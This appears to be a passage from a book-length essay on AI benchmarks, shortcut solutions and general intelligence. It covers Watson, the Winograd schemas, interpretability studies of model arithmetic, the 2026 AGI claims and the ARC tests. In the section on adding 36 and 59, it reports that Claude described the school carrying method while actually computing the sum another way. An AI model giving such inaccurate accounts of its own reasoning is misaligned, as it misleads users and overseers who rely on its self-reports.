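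Still, the method was hard to transfer to medicine for fairly clear reasons. On *Jeopardy!* the answer is nearly always a name or short phrase that appears somewhere in the stored text, so a search can find it and the scoring programs only have to recognize it. No text states the best treatment for a particular woman of 71 with two other illnesses and a bad reaction to her last drug. IBM had many thousands of past clues for training the weights, each with one agreed answer. For cancer it had a few hundred invented cases, and the answers reflected what doctors at one hospital preferred, which may partly explain why Danish doctors disagreed. A clue is also a self-contained sentence, while a patient's record may contain years of notes full of abbreviations and contradictions. Getting 85% of its answers right was enough for Watson to compete with champions, because a player can win despite a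 few wrong answers, but a doctor needs to know which 15% are wrong.

### One word that changes the answer

In 2010, a few months before Watson's match, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a much smaller test. In its best-known item, the test-taker reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and has to say which object "it" refers to. Most people answer "the trophy" without noticing that "it" could also refer to the suitcase. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes to the suitcase. Pairs of sentences like this are called Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972.

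Levesque wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He thought it rewarded evasion, since jokes and changes of subject can hide a chatbot's lack of understanding. He made a broader argument about tricks in a 2013 lecture, *On Our Best Behaviour*. One example was the question of whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. A person thinks of the crocodile's short legs and the height of the hedges, and says no. A program could reach the same answer without using any facts about crocodiles' bodies, by searching for mentions of crocodiles in steeplechases and finding none.

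Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern explain in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* that the changed word in a schema is meant to block such tricks. A rule that ignores this word, such as "choose the first thing mentioned", gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets one right and one wrong. The examiners pick one version of each pair at random, so the rule scores 50% on average, the same as guessing.

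A program could still use the changed word as a shortcut. If a sentence says that some women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, the fact that women can be pregnant and pills can't is enough alone to settle who "they" are. Similarly, "racecar" often appears with "fast" in writing. Levesque and colleagues therefore excluded pairs like these and wanted the rest to be "Google-proof", so that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would give the answers. They thought the most likely way to pass was to give a machine explicit knowledge about space, time, emotions and so on, and procedures for reasoning with it.

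They didn't require this approach, however. If statistical methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it." But in the same paper they wrote that a system using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything that simulates reasoning, would not be in the spirit of the test. People could therefore disagree about what a statistical success would mean.

In February 2011 Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who had composed most of the Winograd schemas, that a prize would attract clever engineers who would find tricks for this one narrow kind of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. For a few years nobody came close. Six systems entered the only formal contest, in 2016, which began with 60 pronoun problems taken mostly from published writing. The best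 system got 58% right. No prizes were awarded, according to NYU's web page *The Winograd Schema Challenge*.

### Choosing the more probable sentence

The approach that eventually worked is very simple. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, so it can also give one to a whole sentence, by multiplying the probabilities of its words:

*P*(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) = *P*(*w*₁) × *P*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × *P*(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

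Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the pronoun with each of the two possible answers and checked which version the model gave a higher probability. They got better results on the schemas when they counted only the probability of the words after the replacement. The table uses invented probabilities for the trophy sentence to show why.

| Replacement for "it" | Probability of the replacement | "is" | "too" | "big" | Last three words together | Including the replacement |
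|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the trophy | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.0060 | 0.000060 |
| the suitcase | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0015 | 0.000075 |

In this example, the model gives "the suitcase" a higher probability than "the trophy" before it reaches "big", the word that determines the answer. Including these probabilities gives the wrong answer. The last three words alone favour the trophy by four to one, entirely because of "big".

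This is close to what happened in the real models. Trinh and Le looked for the words whose probability changed most between the two versions. In 97 of 133 questions, the word that decides the answer was among the top two, although nobody had identified that word for the models.

Their combination of 14 models got 63.7% of the 273 original schemas right, compared with 52.8% for the best earlier system. They took this as a sign of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge", which was generous, since a person who knew 27% of the answers and guessed the rest would get about the same score. They had also trained some of the models on web documents chosen because their wording overlapped with the test questions, though they didn't use the answers to choose them. Walid S. (2018), in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, replied that methods based on data could not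 be serious models of the reasoning people use to understand language.

### From 64% to human level

The scores then rose quickly. The table gives some of the results collected in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). BERT, RoBERTa and T5 are language models from Google and Facebook, and the other two are from OpenAI.

| Year | System | Original schemas | WinoGrande |
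|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's 14 models | 63.7% | |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% | |
| 2019 | BERT, trained further on pronoun problems | 72.5% | |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, trained further on WinoGrande | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| 2021 | T5, trained further on WinoGrande and other common-sense questions | | 91.3% |
| | People | 92.1% (on 143 of them) | 94% |

Vid Kocijan, *The Defeat*'s first author, achieved the 72.5% result while he was a graduate student. Hovy had predicted that a graduate student would do it.

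In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues presented 44,000 problems similar to the Winograd schemas. They suspected that language models were doing well on the original schemas for the wrong reasons. People who write many test questions tend to repeat themselves without noticing, and a model can learn their habits. For example, one paid contributor wrote that a monkey loved the balls and ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting. A solver can tell that "them" means the balls without knowing anything about monkeys, because "exciting" and "loved" are both positive words.

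To remove such items, the researchers used a language model to turn each problem into a list of numbers, then trained 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the collection. A problem became a candidate for removal if at least three-quarters of the classifiers could guess its answer from the numbers alone. The researchers discarded up to 500 candidates at a time and repeated the process until few candidates were left. About 12,000 problems remained. People got 94% right, and the best model got 79.1%.

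This gap lasted less than two years. The collection also worked very well as training data, and RoBERTa scored 90.1% on the original schemas after training on it. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that this score might reflect how many accidental clues the two tests shared.

### Was the test flawed, or did the models learn some common sense?

Two of the test's three designers, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, co-wrote *The Defeat* with Kocijan and others. They concede that Hofstadter was right. They say they were wrong to assume that, because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to as well. In their view, solving the schemas is "not even guaranteed to be progress" towards reliable common sense. Someone who understands why a trophy won't fit in a suitcase can use the same knowledge to load a van, follow a story about packing or write a program for a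 robot. Choosing the right noun doesn't show that a model can do any of these things.

They and others also found faults in the test. In 37 of the 273 original sentences, simple word associations are enough to find the answer. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and "it" needs repairing, and people write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees. Many schemas were online, so they could have been in language models' training data. WinoGrande has faults too. In one problem that survived the filtering, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank "were square", so the sentence contains the answer. Yanai Elazar and colleagues showed in 2021 that existing models scored considerably lower under stricter conditions. Models that chose the right noun also often couldn't pick out the correct explanation for the choice.

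These faults don't explain the whole result. RoBERTa got about 246 of the 273 original sentences right. Even if that included all 37 of the easy ones, it also got 209 of the other 236, or 89%. A rule that ignored the changed word would have scored only about 50%, so the model must have been responding to changes such as "big" to "small", and usually in the right direction. There may be subtler accidental clues that nobody has found, but they would have to work in sentences on subjects as different as suitcases, tuition fees and sacks of potatoes.

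Memorization looks like a weak explanation too. OpenAI found that nearly half of the schemas had appeared somewhere in GPT-3's training text, but its score was only about 2.6% lower on the rest. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) also found that memorization made little difference to scores on WinoGrande. But when the researchers reworded each problem so that the blank came at the end, every model did worse. The largest Llama 2 model, for example, fell from 78% to 70%. They concluded that WinoGrande overstates the models' reasoning. But moving the blank also changed the scoring. In the original version they compared the probabilities of the words after the blank, and in the new one they compared the probabilities of the two answers. As the trophy example shows, a model may give one answer a higher probability simply because it is a likelier phrase, so part of the drop could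 come from the new scoring. The models they tested were also well behind the best of 2025.

GPT-3's score of 88.3% is harder to dismiss than RoBERTa's. RoBERTa had trained on tens of thousands of similar problems, which can teach a system a lot about one type of question without teaching it much else. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's criticisms applied to models with special training. Learning to predict text could plausibly help with the schemas, because people who write about packing know that large things don't fit into small ones, and their sentences reflect this. A model that learns this pattern will better predict text about suitcases, boxes and parking spaces.

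Both readings are partly right. The schemas were a poor test of general common sense, since a few hundred short sentences cover very little of it and a solver never has to act on the answer. But the models had apparently learned some everyday knowledge from text, at least in a form they could use to predict more text. Researchers had to test the same models on other tasks to find out how far that knowledge went.

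### What happened to the two methods

Hofstadter had expected engineers to invent tricks for one type of sentence. Most of the 2016 contestants did something like this by giving their programs the specific knowledge needed for the published examples, and these programs did no better than chance on new ones. Trinh and Le instead found a successful way to answer the schemas with language models, which researchers were already training on all kinds of text for other purposes.

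This made the method easy to extend. To move Watson from quiz clues to cancer, IBM had to find new sources, new training cases and new ways to read its input. A language model can attempt any task people can put into words, including translation, programming and the kind of trivia Watson was built for. GPT-3 answered many trivia questions without searching documents or running separate scoring programs. Text prediction, usually followed by further training, became the basis of the broadest AI systems so far.

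It would have been hard to guess from the methods themselves which one would work on other tasks. Watson analysed grammar, checked dates and reasoned about geography, which looks more like thinking than choosing the likelier of two sentences does. Critics had good reasons to call both methods tricks, but that word only described how the machines got their answers.

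## Language models: broad ability from unfamiliar internal methods

Deep Blue, AlphaGo and Watson each did one kind of thing, but a single language model can draft a contract, translate a letter and find a mistake in a program. This breadth raises Dreyfus's question of whether language models work the way people do. For years it was hard to tell, because a trained network is a huge set of numbers that no programmer chose. Researchers have now traced some of what happens inside these networks, starting with skills simple enough to follow.

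### How a model adds 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 from the right. Six and nine make 15, so they write 5, carry 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does the same sum when it answers immediately.

Individual numbers inside a network rarely have a clear meaning. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the first, using components called features. Each feature becomes active for something recognizable, such as a number near 60 or a number ending in 9. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, and found two paths running side by side:

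- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path fixes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.

The model needs both paths to get the answer. Suppose the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97. That range contains ten whole numbers, and only 95 ends in 5. Any estimate that narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers is good enough, so the model never has to carry a digit. It also needs to store very little, because a table of last digits has 100 entries, while a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 has 10,000.

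When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. They suggest that it learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but separately learned to add, because predicting text rewarded it for correct sums. The false explanation doesn't by itself make the model unlike us. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described many experiments in which people confidently gave wrong reasons for their own choices.

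The last-digit step was also useful outside arithmetic problems. The same feature became active in a list of references to papers in the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995, and the model again had to add numbers ending in 6 and 9. Nobody had presented this as a sum, so even a small part of a non-human method can be useful in an unexpected context.

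These tracing methods are still limited. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their second network only approximates the first.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons in four open models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, using short problems in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. To find the parts that mattered, they replaced some of a model's activity with its activity on a different problem and checked whether the answer changed. Between 1% and 2% of the neurons in a layer were enough to account for most correct answers.

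Most of these neurons followed simple rules of thumb. A neuron might become active whenever the result lies in a certain range, for example, and make every number in that range a more likely answer. Take 226 − 68, and suppose there are just three rules:

| Rule | 148 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | | ✓ | ✓ |
| The result is between 140 and 160 | ✓ | ✓ | |
| The result ends in 8 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

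Only 158 satisfies all three rules, though no single rule identifies it. Real models combine many more rules. When the researchers disabled the neurons for a rule, the model lost more accuracy on problems where the rule applied than on others. They concluded that the models were relying on a "bag of heuristics" rather than on memorized answers or a proper algorithm.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found a more orderly method in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). The three models they studied represent a number internally as something like a point on a helix that repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The models add by doing something like turning the hands of several clocks. The two accounts may be compatible, since a neuron that responds to one position on the ten-hour clock would seem to follow a rule about last digits.

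A child who has learned to carry can add numbers of any length, given enough paper, but the rules a language model learned from short sums may not work for long ones. Models now usually get round this by writing out the steps or running a program, which means using a method that people invented.

### Predicting orbits without learning Newton's law

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that, unlike Kepler's finding, also applied to other problems, such as tides and falling apples.

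Keyon Vafa and colleagues used this contrast in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. The model had 109 million adjustable weights and learned to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

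The researchers then trained the model a little further to output the force on a planet. Newton's law gives this as

*F* = *G* · *m*₁ · *m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A model that had already worked out the forces in order to predict the orbits should have needed few examples. Instead its forces were poor. The researchers used a program to search for a short formula that matched them, and it found physically meaningless ones, with a different formula for each sample of solar systems. The same search did recover Newton's law from a simple predictor that had access to the true masses and positions.

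They also gave three large language models, including OpenAI's o3, some positions with the correct forces and asked for the remaining forces. The formulas that fitted these answers were also wrong, although such models can recite Newton's law when asked.

This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee understanding that transfers. It is weaker evidence about what prediction can lead to, because the orbit model was small and nothing in its training required it to represent forces. A 2026 follow-up by Ziming Liu and colleagues, *From Kepler to Newton*, got different results from the same type of network. They had the network output positions as continuous quantities instead of choosing from a list of values, and they added noise to its training positions. The network then fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it could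 no longer fit a curve to a long stretch of orbit, and it represented forces instead.

So the failure isn't inherent to transformers or prediction. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for, so they could choose restrictions that favoured it. Someone looking for an unknown law would have to guess which restrictions to impose.

### How broad current models are

A model can have broad abilities even if its internal methods look like a collection of tricks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 that length was about an hour, on mostly software tasks. METR's original chart showed it doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).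 A November 2026 update added much longer tasks and showed that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

Abilities outside software are harder to measure on one scale, but they range widely. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) lists tasks that OpenAI showed or said in September 2026 its new model could do, including formatting a legal contract, building a 3D game, laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (AGI Society, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of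 expert questions from many disciplines. Models have also solved famous open problems in mathematics.

Language models do less well where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the recent speed-up in progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

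This matters for the argument about shortcuts because many jobs depend on judgements that nobody can check automatically, such as which research project is worth a year's work. Still, language models can at least attempt such tasks, while Deep Blue could only play chess.

### The dispute over whether this is general AI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether this model counts. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he is less sure where the line falls, and thinks the previous model, Astra or the next one will cross most people's threshold. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler (2026) quotes this remark in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* before concluding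 that the term has become marketing.

Three days after the briefing, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." In August he had been less enthusiastic, telling investors that AGI had arrived "for many tasks" but that such milestones were "kind of senseless", according to Duprey (2026) in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*. Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was his second such declaration of the year. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society notes, so it is hard to say what would prove them wrong.

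In February, *Nature* had published a more careful case, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026). They take general intelligence to mean enough breadth and depth of ability. They argue that it requires neither perfection nor resemblance to human thinking, since no person is good at everything and a mind could work differently from ours. Their evidence includes a 2025 Turing test in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines already exist.

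Chen and colleagues also respond to the objection that language models have no model of the world. They say that a world model only requires the ability to predict what would happen if things were different, and that language models can predict what happens if you drop a glass instead of a pillow. Vafa's results suggest a stricter standard, because a system may predict well in familiar cases, such as a dropped glass, without having learned anything that helps in unfamiliar ones.

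Some of the disagreement comes from treating general AI as the top of a single scale. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separates how many things a system can do from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while early language models were general but not very good. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that AGI therefore arrived with language models. Agüera y Arcas thinks that predicting text well, though a single task, requires learning about nearly everything people write about.

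Two researchers who helped establish AGI as a field disagree. Joscha Bach says a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from less reading. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and says it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and lacks a creative spark. Goertzel's standard seems too high for this purpose, since most people couldn't do everything he can.

Bach's objection is harder to answer, because general AI also includes the ability to learn new tasks. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, much as KataGo's do between games. Brockman answered in the Stratechery interview that models can write notes to themselves and read them later, and that this has worked surprisingly well. He considers how a system stores its memories a detail. That seems right if the notes let a model master a new job as a person would, but a skill like judging what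 a client wants may be hard to write down.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, has said what would change his mind. He and Miles Brundage, who had urged caution about AlphaGo, agreed on ten very different tasks, from following the plot of a new film to writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. According to AGI Society, they would take success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

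### Block's lookup-table machine

Chen and colleagues judge intelligence mainly by what a system can do. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that this can't be enough. He imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation for an hour, and described how to build one:

1. List every string of text that two people could type in an hour.
2. Keep only the strings in which one side's replies are all sensible.
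3. When the judge types something, find a stored string that begins with it, and send the reply that comes next in that string.
4. When the judge types again, find a stored string that begins with the whole conversation so far, and continue in the same way.

This machine would pass any Turing test of up to an hour. Yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the thinking went into compiling the list. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

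Nobody could build the machine. Even if a speaker had only two sensible choices at each word, a 1,000-word conversation could go in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰¹, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block accepted this but replied that his point was about what intelligence *is*, so the machine only had to be possible in principle. He was right about that, but the machine's size matters a great deal when we use behaviour as evidence of intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2014 that because no physical machine could memorize enough conversations, a machine that passes a realistic Turing test must be doing something else.

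The same reasoning shows why some tests are easier to cheat than others. A table of all sums of two numbers below 100 would fit on a large poster, so a system could answer those sums correctly by looking them up. Good conversation rules out such a table but leaves many other methods possible, including a very large collection of rules of thumb.

Block allowed that Martians might process information quite differently from people and still be intelligent. He objected to his own machine because it did hardly any processing at all. So his argument shows that anyone who thinks language models are intelligent should care about what happens inside them, but not that the models lack intelligence.

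### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think it is a mistake to rank minds on one line, with narrow AI below people and superintelligence above. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals. Intelligence is more general when it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments, but there is no neutral way to weigh possible goals against each other. People can't sense electric fields in water or compute a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and we don't usually count that against our general intelligence.

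Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it does it. When Claude adds numbers, its behavior is familiar but its method is strange. They expect strange intelligences to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make. Their example is image-recognition networks, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the networks were responding consistently to patterns that people can't see but that do help to identify objects. This finding contradicted some researchers' view that the mistakes proved the networks had learned nothing real.

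They conclude that a bizarre failure on one task, or a brilliant performance on one such as an IQ test, does not by itself show whether a system has general intelligence. A person who can't count the letters in a word would probably be bad at law, but a machine that can't count them may still be good at it.

This defence can become too convenient, since any failure can be called strange. Failures count for more when they affect an ability that many tasks require. Misreading a doctored photograph barely affects a system's other abilities, but being unable to tell a useful experiment from a useless one would limit it throughout science. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view also doesn't make all comparisons arbitrary. They grant that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Chess machines are also narrower than language models by almost any such measure.

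### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* and deny that people are general at all. They argue that evolution made us good at what our survival required, and that we feel general only because we can't see our blind spots. For example, they say Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people, and an ordinary computer can beat him easily.

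Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The reply is true, but it proves less than it seems to. There are roughly one million strings of 20 binary digits, and about 2 to the power of a million ways to assign a yes or no to every string. Nearly all of these assignments are patternless, so no learner could do better than memorize the answers. Every finite mind fails at almost all of these problems, but almost none of them matter to anyone. The reply also doesn't affect definitions of general AI that measure it against people, because those definitions don't depend on people being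 able to do everything.

Goldfeder and colleagues' practical claim, which is more important, is that a system that concentrates on a narrow task will usually beat one that spreads its resources over many. This holds for chess, where specialized engines are far stronger than language models, but it has often failed for language. There, models trained on all kinds of text overtook programs built for single tasks, apparently because the tasks draw on the same knowledge. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves want systems that can quickly learn to surpass people at anything important, which is a broad ability by most standards.

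### Does learning from human writing make the method human?

Deep Blue's search was not modeled on human thinking, but language models learn from an enormous record of people explaining, arguing and solving problems step by step. One could object that their method is therefore much closer to ours, and that grouping them with a chess machine is misleading.

There is evidence that language models sometimes use methods similar to human ones. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that features for Texas became active as a step towards the answer, "Austin". A person might work it out the same way. When the model wrote rhyming verse, features for a possible rhyme were active before it began the line. Models also share some human weaknesses. The argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, but people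 tend to accept arguments like this because the conclusion is true. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models tend to make the same kind of mistake.

But people write down only part of what they do. A textbook shows how to carry a digit, but not how a brain recalls that six and nine make 15. Training on text can pass on the written steps, but the network has to develop its own methods for the rest. Claude's two answers about 36 + 59 fit this well, since it learned its explanation from people but apparently developed its own way to calculate the sum.

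Language models also develop these abilities differently from people. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, perhaps 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by adolescence. Musser notes that people who lose language through brain damage can often still do mathematics or play chess, while language and reasoning are not clearly separated in language models. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer however the model reached it, so as developers rely on it more, models are less constrained to follow the steps that people write down.

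The objection weakens the comparison with Deep Blue, whose designers also put human knowledge into it, but only about chess. Human writing covers most of what people think about, so a model trained on it could become broad even if its method were unlike ours. But its breadth might be limited to subjects people have written a great deal about. Finding out which is true requires testing the model on problems unlike any that people have written about.

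## ARC: a test built to block shortcuts

Chollet proposed a test of this kind in 2019, in the paper that warns against judging machines by their skill at chess. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a collection of small visual puzzles, each with its own rule. People can mostly solve them without practice, but language models did very badly on them for five years. By November 2026 the best models had nearly perfect scores on the original puzzles and on two harder versions. People still disagree about how much general ability those scores show.

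### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Chollet's measure of intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks that matter more. The parts are:

- Skill is the average score the system reaches after it has trained on the task.
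- Generalization difficulty, from 0 to 1, is how far the test departs from what the system was prepared for.
- Priors are the relevant information that the system has before it starts on the task.
- Experience is the relevant new information that it receives while training.

Chollet defines the last three in terms of the lengths of programs. *H*(*S*) is the length of the shortest program *S* that does the task well enough, and *H*(*S*|*X*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when it can use *X*. If *M* is the system before training and *T* is the shortest program that gets a perfect score in training, then

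priors = (*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*M*)) / *H*(*S*)

generalization difficulty = *H*(*S*|*T*,*M*) / *H*(*S*)

A system whose built-in knowledge supplies a fifth of the solution has priors of 0.2. To measure experience, Chollet adds up how much each new piece of data could shorten the missing part of the solution, over all the training steps, and divides the total by *H*(*S*). A fact counts as new until the system has learned it. If a fast learner needs only the first 10 steps of a course and a slow one needs all 100, Chollet counts 10 steps for the fast learner and 100 for the slow one.

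Suppose two systems score 90% on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.3, while the second needs a hundred times as much because it has to see the same things repeatedly.

| System | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30 | 0.015 |

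The two systems would tie on an ordinary leaderboard, but on Chollet's measure the first is about 60 times as intelligent at this task. The ratio is below 100 because both systems also started with some built-in knowledge. A third system whose programmers had written in the whole solution would score zero, because nothing in the test would be new to it.

Only information relevant to the task counts in the denominator. When a language model is tested on a visual puzzle, having practised on a million similar puzzles lowers the ratio a great deal, while having read a lot of poetry barely changes it.

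Nobody can calculate this measure exactly for a real system, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case. Outsiders also rarely know everything a company trained its model on. With ARC, Chollet tried instead to keep priors and experience about the same for every test-taker, so that the scores would reflect how well each one learned.

### What an ARC puzzle looks like

An ARC puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, each made up of an input and its output, and then one more input without its output. In one puzzle, every input has a red shape and a blue shape, and in every output the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. The solver has to work out this rule and draw the missing output from scratch. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells with ten colours, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong, though the original rules allowed three tries.

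The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of ideas that people seem to have from birth or very early on. These ideas are that objects hold together and don't vanish, that some things act to reach goals, that small numbers can be compared, and that shapes have properties such as symmetry and an inside and an outside. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things, so a well-read test-taker should have no advantage.

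Chollet published 800 of the 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 secret so that developers could not build their solutions into a program. He also wanted it to be hard to generate extra practice material, so most of the puzzles were made by hand. If a program had generated them, someone could have worked out its pattern.

### o3 and the first version

The first ARC competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). (Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests.) Like Deep Blue, the winner relied on brute-force search. In the 2024 competition, a neural network reached 53.5% through test-time training, in which the system adjusts its weights using a puzzle's examples before answering.

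General-purpose language models did much worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 used six samples per puzzle to get that score, and scored 87.5% with 1,024 samples. At prices the foundation later revised, the six-sample run cost about $26 per puzzle and the 1,024-sample run about $4,560. People had solved such puzzles for about $5 each.

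Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. In his view, earlier language models stored millions of small programs and fetched one that seemed to fit, which doesn't work on a new kind of problem. He thought o3 could combine such programs into a new one by searching through possible chains of reasoning, somewhat as AlphaZero searches through moves. He was guessing, because OpenAI had not said how o3 worked. He also wrote that he didn't think o3 was AGI yet, since it still failed on some very easy puzzles.

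OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Chollet had published them for that purpose, so the rules allowed this. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much of the score came from familiarity with the format. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version.

### The second version fell faster

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, such as ones that require several steps in order. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the original. In May 2025 Chollet and his colleagues reported that o3 scored 3% on the new test.

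| Version | Early score | Best score for GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | under 1% (frontier models, March 2026) | 100%, with an adapted setup |

The November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Smaller systems improved too. The winner of the 2025 competition, in which entries had to run on limited hardware without an internet connection, scored 24%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the next winner scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%.

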